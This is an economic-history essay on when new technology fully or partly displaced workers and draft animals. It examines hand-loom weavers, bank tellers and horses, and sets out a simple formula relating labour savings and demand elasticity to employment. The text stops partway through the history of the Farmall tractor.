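# When new technology displaced workers and draft animals totally, and when only partly

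## What counts as total and as partial displacement

Technological displacement is the loss of work by people or animals when a machine or a new method does what they used to do. The share of the work that a machine can do does not reliably predict how many jobs will be lost. During the 19th century, machinery removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, the economist James Bessen (2016) attributes this rise to much lower prices, which led people to buy far more cloth. The automatic elevator, by contrast, eliminated the occupation of elevator operator, because passengers could ride without an operator and additional rides created no work for one.

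Displacement is total when the old kind of worker, animal or method disappears from ordinary production and survives at most in sport, ceremony or luxury niches. It is partial when the technology takes over some of the work but the old kind of worker or animal stays in production, in smaller, equal or larger numbers. Partial displacement can still be harsh, as when an occupation loses nine jobs in ten and then holds steady.

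### Tasks, occupations, kinds of labour and single jobs

People arguing about displacement often conflate the loss of a task, of an occupation or method, of a whole kind of labour, and of one person's job. These losses do not always occur together.

A task is a single piece of work, such as connecting a telephone call, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks done by one kind of worker. An occupation can survive the loss of a task. Software now flags possible tumours on medical scans and helps to draft the reports, yet radiologists are in higher demand than ten years ago, partly because the population is ageing. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* distinguishes the task of reading a scan from the job of radiology.

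An occupation can also shrink while other people take over its work. Before the 1980s, graphic designers drew a page, sent it to typesetters to compose, marked the corrections and sent it back. Desktop publishing software let the designers compose and revise pages themselves. Typesetting jobs fell and design jobs grew, as Bessen describes, so the software displaced typesetters without displacing human labour as a whole.

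Displacing a whole kind of labour, such as all horses or all people, is a much larger change than displacing it from one type of work. Railways replaced horses in long-distance haulage, but horses still had plenty of other work until the combustion engine replaced them in most of that too.

A person can lose their job even as their occupation grows. In Bessen's model of an occupation that adopts computers, learning the new tools costs every worker the same amount. More skilled workers earn that cost back, but less skilled newcomers no longer find the occupation worth entering, even if employers are hiring. Conversely, an occupation can disappear with hardly any dismissals if employers stop recruiting and wait for workers to retire.

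Mixing up tasks and occupations has produced some bad forecasts. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, with a group of machine learning specialists, judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Three years later, Bessen observed that machines had not completely taken over any of them. Three years is a short test, but the judgement concerned technology that already existed, so either the group had overrated the machines or the economic and technical obstacles to using them were large.

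### Substitution, scale and upkeep

When a machine does part of a job, it affects the number of workers in two ways. The substitution effect is the fall in labour needed per unit of output. The scale effect is the rise in labour needed because cheaper output sells in larger quantities. Economists who model work as a set of tasks usually speak of a displacement effect and a productivity effect, the terms used in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026).

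The scale effect is related to the Jevons paradox, which dates from 1865 and holds that using a fuel more efficiently can raise the total amount people burn. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) applies the idea to labour, with two conditions. Buyers must respond strongly to a lower price, and the technology must be a poor substitute for the human part of the work. The second condition matters because extra sales create jobs only if making the extra units still takes people.

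How strongly buyers respond is the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Economists call demand elastic if the figure is above 1 and inelastic if it is below. The figure for a given product can change a lot over time. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains why with an idea from the 19th-century French writer Jules Dupuit, who noticed that people put different values on different uses of the same good. At a high price a household buys cloth for its first set of clothes and nothing else. As the price drops it buys more clothes, and eventually curtains. While most of these uses are still too expensive, a price cut brings in many new purchases; once people have nearly all the cloth they want, a further cut brings in very few. Bessen's rough estimates for the United States follow this path:

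| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

These are the end points of fitted curves, so the exact values deserve little weight. But the direction is clear enough to show that the same kind of labour-saving improvement can add jobs to a young industry and remove them from a mature one.

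Substitution and scale concern how much labour an industry needs. Upkeep cost is what it takes to keep a worker or an animal available for work, and if earnings fall below it, the work is not worth offering or buying. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *In The City*, experts compared the cost of a city horse's feed, shelter and veterinary care with the freight it moved or the grain it milled, and argued that for some tasks the horse was a better bargain than steam. A cheaper machine limits what anyone will pay for the same work. If that limit falls below the cost of feed, the owner gives up the horse, even though it can pull as much as before. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* reproduces a passage about the working horses of England, saying that there was always some wage at which all of them could have kept their jobs, but that wage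 did not pay for their feed.

People also have an upkeep cost, in food, housing and travel to work. But they often refuse work that pays well above bare subsistence, because they have a better job or some other income.

### How many jobs remain

A short formula combines substitution and scale. Let s be the fraction of labour per unit of output that the machine removes, θ (theta) labour's share of unit cost, and ε (epsilon) the elasticity of demand. Let the original price, output and employment each equal 1.

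After automation a unit takes 1 − s as much labour. Its cost drops by θs, since only the labour part of the cost shrinks, and the price drops with it to 1 − θs. At that price people buy (1 − θs)^(−ε) times as many units. Labour per unit multiplied by units sold gives employment after automation relative to employment before:

(1 − s) × (1 − θs)^(−ε)

Suppose a machine halves the labour per unit (s = 0.5) in an industry where labour makes up 80% of cost (θ = 0.8). The price falls to 0.6 of its old level. With a demand elasticity of 2, sales rise to about 2.78 times their old level, and employment rises to 0.5 × 2.78, or about 1.39 times its old level. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise to only about 1.29 times their old level, and employment falls to about 0.65 of its old level.

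The break-even elasticity in this example is about 1.36. In Bessen's model it is 1, because he treats labour as the only cost (θ = 1), so a saving in labour lowers the price by the same proportion. When there are other costs, the price falls by less, so the break-even elasticity is higher.

Larger values of s give a less obvious pattern. The table keeps θ at 0.8.

| Labour removed per unit | Price | Jobs if ε = 0.5 | Jobs if ε = 2 | Jobs if ε = 3 |
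|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.39 | 2.31 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.56 | 3.91 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.19 | 1.28 | 4.56 |
| 98% | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.98 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an elasticity of 2, employment keeps growing until the machine has removed three quarters of the labour needed per unit, and it drops below its starting level only at about 94%. Employment then falls quickly, because labour per unit approaches zero while sales can never grow more than 25-fold, since even free labour would leave the other 20% of cost in place.

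At s = 1 employment is zero whatever the demand, but with an elasticity of 3, an industry that still uses 2% of its old labour per unit has twice its original workforce. Bessen therefore insists on distinguishing occupations that machines have mostly taken over from those they have taken over completely. For the same reason, the last few tasks in a job matter much more than their share of the working day would suggest.

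The formula leaves out a good deal:

- It assumes that price follows cost. A firm without much competition can keep the saving as profit, which weakens the scale effect. When American banks installed automated teller machines (ATMs), a transaction cost them 27 cents at the machine against $1.07 at the counter, and as Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, remarks, a bank could pass the difference on in lower fees or pocket it.
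- It holds wages and all other costs fixed, so the machine itself adds nothing to the cost of a unit. This flatters the scale effect. Fixed wages also rule out by assumption what happened to the horse, whose work lost its value until it no longer covered the feed.
- It uses one elasticity for the whole price change, although Bessen's estimates show elasticity falling as products get cheaper.
- It allows for no growth in income or population. Over the long run this matters enormously. During the 19th century labour productivity in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth a hundredfold, and part of that extra cloth went to a population that was itself growing and getting richer.

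The formula is therefore best for comparing cases. It is not much good for forecasting a particular industry decades ahead.

### Automation, obsolescence and self-service

Bessen uses "automation" only when machines take over one or more tasks of an occupation, either doing them outright or reducing the human time they take. Complete automation covers every task in the occupation. In a shorter account of the same research, Bessen says this necessarily reduces employment in the occupation. Partial automation covers only some of the tasks and can raise or lower employment.

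He separates this from obsolescence, where people stop buying what the occupation produced. The car ended the work of carriage makers this way, although it also created jobs building car bodies. Self-service differs from both because it shifts work to the customer. At an airline ticket kiosk, the traveller does what the ticket agent used to do, and the total labour may stay the same or even increase.

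In the formula, automation raises s. Obsolescence can leave s unchanged and reduce sales at any given price. Self-service removes paid labour from each unit without necessarily removing any work.

Bessen sees no particular reason to expect large overall job losses from obsolescence or self-service, because neither need reduce the labour that a unit of output takes. For self-service, this reasoning seems too quick, at least if the question is about paid jobs. Frey (2026), in *This Is Why You're Drowning in Busywork*, points out that a paid job disappears whether a firm buys a machine to do an employee's work or leaves that work to its customers. When customers do the work, the hours also drop out of the labour statistics. His main example is the laundresses who were everywhere in many 19th-century cities until households acquired washing machines, running water and electricity and did their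 own washing. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan found that housewives then washed more often and to higher standards than before. Laundresses lost their work to both automation and self-service, because the machine did the scrubbing and their former customers did the rest.

Whether bank tellers count as displaced can depend on the measure used. ATMs took over much of the cash handling, and the average number of tellers in an American branch fell from 21 to about 13. But branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them (deregulation helped), and teller jobs did not collapse. Bessen (2016) described the number of teller jobs as growing, and Oks also says it rose as ATMs spread. Vanguard's chief economist, in Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, calls it "broadly stable" from 1980 to 2010, which is probably safer. Oks quotes the economist David Autor's figures for 1988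 to 2004, when tellers per branch fell by more than a third and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%, changes that roughly cancel out.

Customers then began banking by phone. The number of full-time tellers in the United States fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022, by Oks's count. Schickling reports that 36% of customers banked mainly at branches in 2007 and 9% did in 2025.

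Oks, Frey and Schickling each give a reasonable but different description of how mobile banking eliminated the same bank teller jobs. Oks treats the change as close to obsolescence, because the app made branch visits pointless, and the teller's tasks with them. Frey treats it as self-service, in which customers do the teller's work themselves. Schickling writes that mobile banking automated the whole trip to the bank.

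The number of occupations that automation has ended therefore depends on how one separates automation from obsolescence and self-service. Bessen found that automation eliminated only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator, but this count depends on his classifying telegraph operators as obsolete. If their product was fast long-distance messages, which people never stopped wanting, one could fairly say they were automated. The elevator operator's case also involves some self-service, since the passenger now presses the button.

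Whichever of these labels applies, displacement is total if the old kind of worker, animal or method is no longer in ordinary production, and partial if it still is. The cause still affects what happens next. Lower costs per branch protected tellers while customers kept coming in, but did little for them once customers stayed at home. Even so, about half of the 2010 workforce was still in the job in 2022, so tellers had been only partially displaced by then.

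## Hand-loom weavers and power-loom weavers, 1780 to the 1860s

Britain had about 240,000 cotton hand-loom weavers in 1820 and only about 3,000 in 1862. Over the same decades, factories in Britain and the United States hired growing numbers of weavers to tend power looms. People cite the loss of hand-loom work as a warning about machines and the factory hiring as a reassurance. Both were part of a sequence of events that began when a machine made hand weavers better off.

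### Cheap yarn and well-paid weavers

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps: spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to about 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to about 300 by 1795.

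Spinning machines wiped out hand spinning, which women across England had done at home. The British Academy's *Stranded spinsters* puts the job losses in the hundreds of thousands by the early 19th century. Some former spinners took up the loom, but the new weaving work went mostly to men in the north, and many rural areas elsewhere lost their spinning and got no other industry in its place. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond thought that growing trade soon absorbed everyone the machines had displaced, but this was true at best of the cotton districts.

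All the new yarn still had to be woven, and until at least 1806 nearly every cotton loom in Britain was a hand loom. The statistician George Wood, whose figures Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, counted 108,000 hand-loom weavers in 1788 and 184,000 in 1806.

Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates weavers' earnings by subtracting the price of the yarn and the manufacturer's costs and income from the price of a piece of cloth. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about as much as a building labourer. Weavers of coarse cloth did well around 1780, but by the end of that decade their pay had fallen back to a labourer's level. From the late 1790s they earned more than labourers for about 20 years, and at the peak they earned two or three times as much. Allen treats the difference as a rent, meaning extra pay for a skill that was temporarily scarce.

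### A slow loom that paid

A loom holds the lengthwise threads of a cloth (the warp) taut while a shuttle carries the crosswise thread (the weft) between them. Each pass of the shuttle is called a pick. A good hand weaver averaged about 65 picks a minute over the working day, allowing for stops. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1803. It averaged 35 picks a minute.

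The power loom could compete at about half the speed because a factory ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, while a weaver at home worked about nine and a half. Factory owners also hired women to run it, for less than hand weavers earned. Even so, it would have lost money without the dressing machine, which Thomas Johnson patented in the same year. Warp threads need a coating of flour paste to strengthen them, and hand weavers had to keep stopping to apply it. Once a machine applied the paste beforehand, one weaver with an assistant could run two power looms.

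To find out how much the weavers' high pay mattered, Allen calculated the profits of a mill with 100 power looms at the average prices of 1800 to 1814. Investors expected a return of 10 to 15%. With dressing machines, the model mill earned 10% at 36 picks a minute and 15% at 38, very close to the speed of Horrocks's loom. Allen then repeated the calculation with hand weavers earning only a building labourer's wage. Hand-woven cloth would have been cheaper, at 249 pence a piece instead of 279, and a power loom would have needed about 64 picks a minute to pay. Looms did not reach that speed until around 1820. Allen concludes that if hand weavers had never been so well paid, the power loom might never have been worth developing.

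Evidence from the Ulster linen industry supports the link between wages and the adoption of power looms. Power looms built for cotton could weave linen with small changes, yet Ulster manufacturers still used hand looms in the 1840s, when a man's labour cost about a shilling a day. After the Famine, deaths and emigration pushed wages up, and manufacturers began to install power looms.

But high pay explains the adoption of the power loom better than it explains the first attempts to build one. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, designed a power loom in the mid-1780s and spent about £30,000 trying to perfect it. He did much of this work when, by Allen's own figures, weavers earned no more than labourers.

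### What the machine could weave

The early power loom took over the repeated motions of weaving: raising and lowering the warp threads, throwing the shuttle, beating the new thread into place and winding on the finished cloth. A person still had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken threads and deal with jams. At first the loom could weave only coarse calico. By about 1820 it could handle medium fabrics such as printer's cloth, a standard plain cotton, and later improvements let it weave finer and finer cloth.

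The power loom's speed rose to about 65 picks a minute by 1820, 100 by 1836, 130 in 1842 and 200 by 1860. Historians disagree about how large its advantage was in the early years. David Landes estimated that by the mid-1820s one boy with two power looms could make up to 15 times as much cloth as a cottage weaver. Allen's speeds imply little more than twice as much per hour, or about four times as much per week given the longer factory hours. The lower estimate fits better with the survival of hand weaving for decades afterward.

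### Why hand weaving lasted

Wood's counts for Britain run as follows:

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Factory weavers | All factory workers in cotton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | hardly any | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 126,000 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 75,000 | 208,000 |
| 1847 | 53,000 | no separate count | 277,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | no separate count | 452,000 |

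Hand-loom weavers' pay collapsed well before their employment did. By Wood's estimates, a hand-loom weaver earned 20 shillings a week in 1806, a little over 8 in 1820 and a little over 6 in 1830. Factory workers earned about 10 shillings in both 1806 and 1820. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds from 1818 to 1825, averaging across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

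This fall, which Acemoglu and Johnson connect to the power loom, only partly matches the timing of the loom's spread. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. If each of the 1820 looms ran as fast as a good hand weaver for six long factory days a week, together they could do the work of about 23,000 hand weavers, a tenth of the trade. Between 1806 and 1820, the number of hand weavers grew by 56,000. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start, so high pay attracted newcomers until the pay was no longer high. Overcrowding therefore probably caused much of the fall before 1820. The power loom contributed more afterwards, as the number of machines grew to at least 100,000 by 1833.

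Weavers stayed in the trade partly because they had few other jobs to go to. Until the 1820s the cotton mills were too small to take many of them, and no other industry in Lancashire was booming. The mills also preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Many weavers did not want factory work anyway. At home they chose their own hours and worked alongside their families, and the historian E. P. Thompson described entering the mill as a fall in status, from independent man to "hand". Landes attributed their persistence to obstinacy. Acemoglu and Johnson emphasize the lack of other jobs, which is surely right for the years before 1820. Reluctance probably mattered more later, when the mills were hiring tens of thousands of workers.

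Low pay also kept hand looms in use. By the logic of Allen's model, the less a hand weaver earned, the better a power loom had to be before it was worth buying. Hand weavers could therefore keep working by accepting lower pay, until their earnings fell to what Allen calls bare-bones subsistence and could go no lower.

Power looms totally displaced hand weavers in British cotton, but not worldwide. After cotton had switched to power looms, hand weaving survived in Ulster linen into the 1850s, and eventually as a middle-class craft hobby. It lasted much longer in poorer countries. Indian hand looms were still producing ordinary cloth in the 1940s and 1950s, and Allen draws on Indian studies from those decades for a hand weaver's working day and output.

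### More weavers in American mills

The 98% saving in weaving labour comes from a more optimistic account, *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015), which says that the number of factory weaving jobs still increased. But that count leaves out people weaving at home and starts when there were hardly any weaving factories, so it was almost bound to rise.

The detailed evidence is American. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, compared hand weaving at the start of the nineteenth century with power weaving up to 1902, using records from the Boston Manufacturing Company at Waltham, Massachusetts, mills in nearby Lowell and other groups of mills. The comparison covers only coarse, plain cotton cloth about a yard wide. A weaver in 1902 produced over 25 times as much of this cloth per hour as a weaver a century earlier, a labour saving of about 96%. A saving of 98% would require a fifty-fold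 gain. The difference between the two figures may depend on whether weaving includes preparing the warps, which hand weavers did themselves and the 25-fold comparison leaves out. With either figure, enough work remained to sustain a large occupation.

That work also became more skilled. A weaver ran one hand loom in 1802 but seven or eight power looms in 1902, and each power loom stopped whenever a thread broke or a bobbin ran out. A newcomer might keep a loom running only 20% of the time. Bessen estimates that the major inventions only about doubled the number of looms per weaver. Most of the rest of the increase came from weavers learning to spend less time watching each machine, a finding that Bessen (2012) restates in *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*. Late in the century, weavers' wages rose sharply relative to other workers' wages, the opposite of what had happened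 to hand weavers in Lancashire.

Bessen attributes the growth in jobs to the demand for cloth, which was elastic at first and later became satiated, when people had nearly all the cloth they wanted. In the early 19th century, he writes in the column *Automation and jobs*, the average adult had one set of clothes, and families made much of their cloth at home by a slow process. By the middle of the 20th century, most people had full closets.

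The strongest evidence for this account is that productivity grew at a similar pace when jobs were increasing and when they were disappearing. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) estimates that output per hour in American cotton textiles grew 2.9% a year from 1820 to 1995. Employment rose for much of that time and then fell, from about 350,000 production workers in 1950 to 16,000 in 2011 (including synthetic cloth). Bessen attributes 71% of this loss to productivity rising without enough new demand. For the years after 1995 the share is only 35%, because by then foreign competition was destroying the American clothing industry, which had bought much of the cloth.

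### What else had to grow

Elastic demand alone does not explain the rise in jobs. In the employment formula, a 98% saving in labour with θ at 0.8 and an elasticity of 2 leaves about 43% of the original jobs. Just to keep employment level, sales at any given price would have had to grow 2.3-fold for some other reason.

Population growth could easily supply that. The US census counted 5.3 million people in 1800 and 76 million in 1900, about 14 times as many. Incomes also rose, and factory cloth replaced cloth that families had made for themselves, which moved work from the household into paid employment. Bessen therefore estimates employment by multiplying cloth consumption per person by population, then adjusting for imports and annual hours per worker.

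The assumed labour share of 80% of cost is also too high if it refers to weaving alone. In Allen's figures for British printer's cloth in 1800 to 1814, yarn cost about 189 pence out of a price of 279, or two thirds. The weaver's pay had to come out of the remaining third. If labour's share, θ, is 0.3, the same calculation leaves 4% of the original jobs, and even a population 14 times as large would not restore employment to its original level.

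The power loom could not have made cloth cheap enough by itself. Weavers' jobs also depended on savings in spinning and in growing cotton. The American cotton crop rose from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, and enslaved people on Southern plantations grew much of it. Any estimate of how many weaving jobs cheap cloth created therefore includes jobs that their forced labour made possible.

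### Who bore the loss

In British cotton, the power loom totally displaced hand weaving as a method but only partly displaced weaving as an occupation. It is harder to say how far the occupation shrank. Acemoglu and Johnson write that power-loom weaving never employed anywhere near as many people as hand weaving had at its peak. That is clearly true up to 1833, when the factories had 75,000 weavers. After that, Wood's table no longer separates weavers from spinners, and the total of 452,000 factory workers in 1862 could include far more than 75,000 weavers.

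Even in the industry as a whole, employment fell for well over a decade because the hand trade lost jobs faster than the factories added them. Hand weavers and factory workers together numbered 421,000 in 1833, 330,000 in 1847 and 455,000 in 1862.

The hand weavers, mostly adult men, bore most of the loss. They lost the extra pay their skill had earned, then most of their income, and finally the trade itself. In 1770 a hand weaver and a building labourer in Lancashire earned about the same, but by the middle of the nineteenth century the labourer earned three to four times as much. Women and children filled many of the new factory jobs, and real wages in the cotton mills barely rose between about 1820 and 1850. The gains went mainly to successful mill owners and to people who bought cloth. Weavers in America earned higher pay late in the century, but this did not help the Lancashire families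 who had gone hungry in the 1830s.

### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1817 David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, wrote to the economist John Barton that no new machinery entirely replaced human labour. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. But in 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*, in which he said his opinion had changed considerably.

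In that chapter, Ricardo described an employer who shifts capital into machinery by taking workers off producing food and other necessities and having them build a machine. The machine may keep profits as high as before while the business produces less in total and has less to spend on wages. The owner then loses nothing, but some of the workers are no longer needed. In a letter of the same year, Ricardo considered the extreme case, in which machinery could do all the work that labour did and there would be no demand for labour.

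Why Ricardo changed his mind is uncertain. Several historians of economics have noticed that the chapter closely resembles a pamphlet Barton published in 1817. But Ricardo had already considered and rejected Barton's argument that year, so Acemoglu and Johnson think events are the more likely cause. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on the Poor Laws, where he heard evidence that many workers could not live on their wages. Hand-loom weavers were protesting and petitioning at the time, and their discontent was one cause of a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester that August. Troops broke it up in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

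This reading is plausible, but it depends on timing. Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge that nobody has found the moment when Ricardo changed his view. If overcrowding caused much of the weavers' distress before 1820, he may have drawn a sound conclusion about machines from a case in which machines were not yet the main problem. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors also see less of a reversal in the chapter. They read Ricardo as still expecting higher productivity to raise saving, and eventually the demand for labour.

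Acemoglu and Johnson use the episode to attack what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that anything that raises output per worker will also raise wages. Employers hire according to what one more worker would add, and a machine can lower that amount even while it raises average output per worker. Workers gain if automation creates enough work in related trades, or new tasks that need people. Machine spinning created work for weavers, because its yarn needed weaving. When the power loom arrived, machines were already doing most of the spinning, which was the most closely related trade.

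Acemoglu and Johnson add a political condition taken from Thompson. British workers could not legally bargain as a group, and fewer than one man in ten had the vote before 1832, so they had little means of claiming a share of the gains. Estimates of how long workers in general went without a share depend on the price index used. Between 1815 and 1851, real wages across the economy rose by 25% on Allen's index, which Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, and by 51% on economic historian Gregory Clark's. Hand weavers' pay clearly collapsed on both indices.

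## Horses, 1750 to 1960: growth under railways, collapse under engines

For most of the 19th century, steam engines took over work that horses had done, yet the number of horses kept growing. Petrol engines then replaced horses in nearly all ordinary work in about 50 years. Both engines were faster and stronger than a horse, but petrol engines could do more of the work horses did. Trains could replace horses only along railway lines, and they brought more goods and passengers to stations, where people needed horses for the rest of the trip. Motor vehicles and tractors eventually did the local work too.

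### Railways and the growth of local haulage

Horses had been gaining work for decades before the railways. Shaw-Taylor (2018) used trade directories to map scheduled coach services in England and Wales, and found that a network of long-distance coaches spread across the whole country between 1760 and 1830, along with daily return services into London. Britain was also building canals, where a horse could tow many times the load it could pull on a road. Steam engines already competed with horses at some jobs, and seventeen London breweries were running engines by 1805. But Almeroth-Williams (2013) argues in *The brewery horse and the importance of equine power in Hanoverian London* that horses became more important to the brewing trade during the industrial revolution.

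Where a railway ran alongside a coach road, it destroyed the coach business almost at once. In early 1830, the year the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, 29 coaches a day ran between the two towns. That fell to four by early 1831 and one by 1833, according to *A horse-drawn society?* (2008). *The benefits of railways*, published in the Annual Register in 1832, reports only one coach left after about 18 months of trains, carrying mostly parcels. The train took an hour and three quarters, compared with four hours by coach, and its cheaper seats cost 3 shillings and sixpence, compared with at least 5 shillings.

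Canal boats competed harder with the railway. Before it opened, canals charged 15 shillings a ton between Liverpool and Manchester. The railway charged 10, and the canals cut their rates by 30%, which would have brought them down to 10 shillings and sixpence. The trip still took 20 hours by boat, compared with two by train.

Towns that depended on the coach trade suffered as well. Doncaster had 258 horses in 1839, most of them serving coaches and wagons on the main road north. In 1845, five years after the railway arrived, it had 60, and property there had lost a quarter or more of its value.

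But most roads did not run parallel to a railway. Many led to one, and on those roads traffic grew. The historian F. M. L. Thompson, who called Victorian England a horse-drawn society, estimated that deliveries to and from stations, together with transport inside the larger towns, tripled or quadrupled horse-drawn traffic. *A horse-drawn society?*, which draws on Thompson's work, gives these figures for Britain:

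| Horses in commercial transport | 1851 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling passenger vehicles | 103,000 | 464,000 |
| Pulling freight vehicles | 161,000 | 702,000 |
| Both | 264,000 | 1,166,000 |

The number of transport horses more than quadrupled while Britain's population less than doubled. Freight horses were still increasing in 1911, when there were 832,000.

Railways created work for horses because trains could carry goods and passengers only as far as the station. Thompson wrote that without carts and carriages the railways would have been "like stranded whales". The History of London's *Horses and carriages in the Victorian era* describes how trains brought London fish landed at Hull and Grimsby, which then had to be carted from the terminus to the wholesale market. In the countryside, Turnock writes, carriers who had lost their business on the main roads moved to routes that fed the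 railway and flourished there for the rest of the century. The railway companies also owned many horses. According to Railway Work, Life & Death's *Steam vs horse power*, they had more than 27,000 in 1913, for moving wagons around yards and making local deliveries, and the last one retired only in 1967.

Railways therefore greatly increased demand for horse work, because cheaper long-distance transport meant more short trips at each end. Horse prices rose as a result. The London and South Western Railway paid £44 10s for a horse in 1867 and £54 17s for the same type in 1872.

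Railways caused only part of the growth in horse numbers, because bigger and richer cities would have wanted more cabs and delivery carts anyway. London had about 11,000 horses in 1800, more than 70,000 by mid-century and 200,000 by 1900, or about one for every 20 residents. Mitsuda (2018), in *Incapacitated Horses, Traffic Policing and Spectator Morals in Late Victorian London*, takes these estimates from the historian Ralph Turvey and adds that people had confidently expected the railways to make horses surplus. Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, points out that the great horse-drawn city of 1900 was new rather than a leftover from the time before machines.

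### What the horse counts include

Published totals for horses can differ by a factor of two or more for the same country, because they count different animals. These are the main series:

| Series | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| England, all working horses | 3.25 million (1901) | under 2 million (1924) |
| Britain, horses on farms | 1.51 million (1901) | 0.93 million (1931) |
| England and Wales, horses on farms | 1.31 million (1900) | 0.36 million (1951) |
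| United States, all horses and mules | 4.3 million (1840) | 27.5 million (1910) |
| United States, horses off farms | 3.45 million (1910) | 0.38 million (1925) |
| United States, horses and mules on farms | 26.7 million (1918) | under 3 million (1960) |

The first row comes from the passage reproduced in The Geography of Transport Systems. The second is the sum of two categories, horses used for agriculture and other horses, in the agricultural census figures on Vision of Britain. The third comes from a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Hansard, 1951) and includes foals and unbroken horses that did no work.

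The British series are roughly consistent. The 1.17 million transport horses of 1901 and the 1.51 million farm horses add up to 2.68 million. The other half million or so in the "England" total were probably private riding and carriage horses, pit ponies and others. That total probably covers the whole of Britain. Sources differ slightly on the peak year. The passage gives 1901, while Almeroth-Williams cites Thompson for 1902.

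The Victorian Web takes its 1840 and 1910 totals for the United States from the historian Ann Norton Greene. The other American figures come from Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), an economic study of how tractors replaced horses. Subtracting the 3.45 million horses off farms in 1910 from that year's total of 27.5 million leaves about 24 million on farms, a number that was still growing. Young animals account for much of the farm count. *Reshaping the Landscape* also gives a series for workstock (animals aged three and over), which peaked at 20.7 million in 1923, five years after the count of all ages peaked.

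A head count alone does not measure displacement. In 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines. More than 3.2 million of them lived on farms, more than in 1960, but people kept almost all of them for recreation.

### Cities first

Horses disappeared from American cities much faster than from farms. The off-farm population fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, a loss of 89% in 15 years. The number of workhorses and mules on farms hardly fell over the same period.

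In 1910, *London's 110,000 Horses*, an article in the trade paper Commercial Motor, predicted that nearly all of London's omnibus horses would be gone within about two years. It complained that many other owners had stopped buying new horses but were too nervous to sell the ones they had. American farmers later did much the same.

The difference in timing probably has a lot to do with the variety of the work. A city horse pulled one kind of vehicle along a street, so a motor bus or van that could do this at an acceptable cost could replace it completely. A farm horse ploughed, harrowed, planted, hoed, hauled and harvested, over soft ground and between growing plants, and the first tractors could do only some of this.

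### Why early tractors replaced so few horses

A tractor tows and powers the implements that do the farm work. The first ones, from about 1870, were heavy steam engines on wheels that were liable to explode. Petrol and kerosene models were still enormous in the 1900s. The first commercial success was Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917, which was small and cheap enough for ordinary farms. It made up about three quarters of American tractor sales by the early 1920s.

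The Fordson tractor could pull existing ploughs and grain harvesters, but it was unsuitable for cultivating row crops such as corn and cotton. Farmers cultivate these crops by driving an implement between the rows to kill weeds while the plants are growing. The Fordson would have crushed the plants because it sat low and its wheels were a fixed distance apart.

Gross argues in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (2017) that this limitation explains much of the tractor's slow spread. Economists had usually studied the scale of diffusion, asking why more farmers did not buy a tractor and looking at farm size, credit and prices. Gross also considers the scope of diffusion, which is the number of uses a machine is good for. He cites a 1922 study estimating that fixed-wheel tractors could do 77% of field operations in common grains but only 38% in row crops.

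The tractor could do 38% of the work, but it did not replace 38% of the horses. According to the 1922 study, a whole corn farm could run on five or six horses, and the jobs the tractor could not do still took four to six. A farmer who bought a tractor could therefore sell two horses at most, and perhaps none. Farmers had to keep enough horses for the most demanding remaining job and feed them all year, so giving the other jobs to a tractor left the horses idle more often but barely reduced the cost of keeping them.

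Corn farmers therefore had little reason to buy a tractor, and only about 6% of farms in the six Corn Belt states had one in 1922. Tractors of this type could do some of the ploughing, but they could not replace the whole team of horses. Gross slightly overstates this in saying that they could not replace horses on corn farms at any price.

### The Farmall, and from wheat to corn

Manufacturers knew that a tractor suited to all crops would sell, but they were slow to develop one. Ford had no programme to do so. International Harvester, a maker of farm equipment, was working on the problem by 1919, but in 1921 its executives voted to stop funding the work. Money the firm's president had set aside kept it going. The company built 214 prototypes of its Farmall tractor in 1924 and began selling it the next year.

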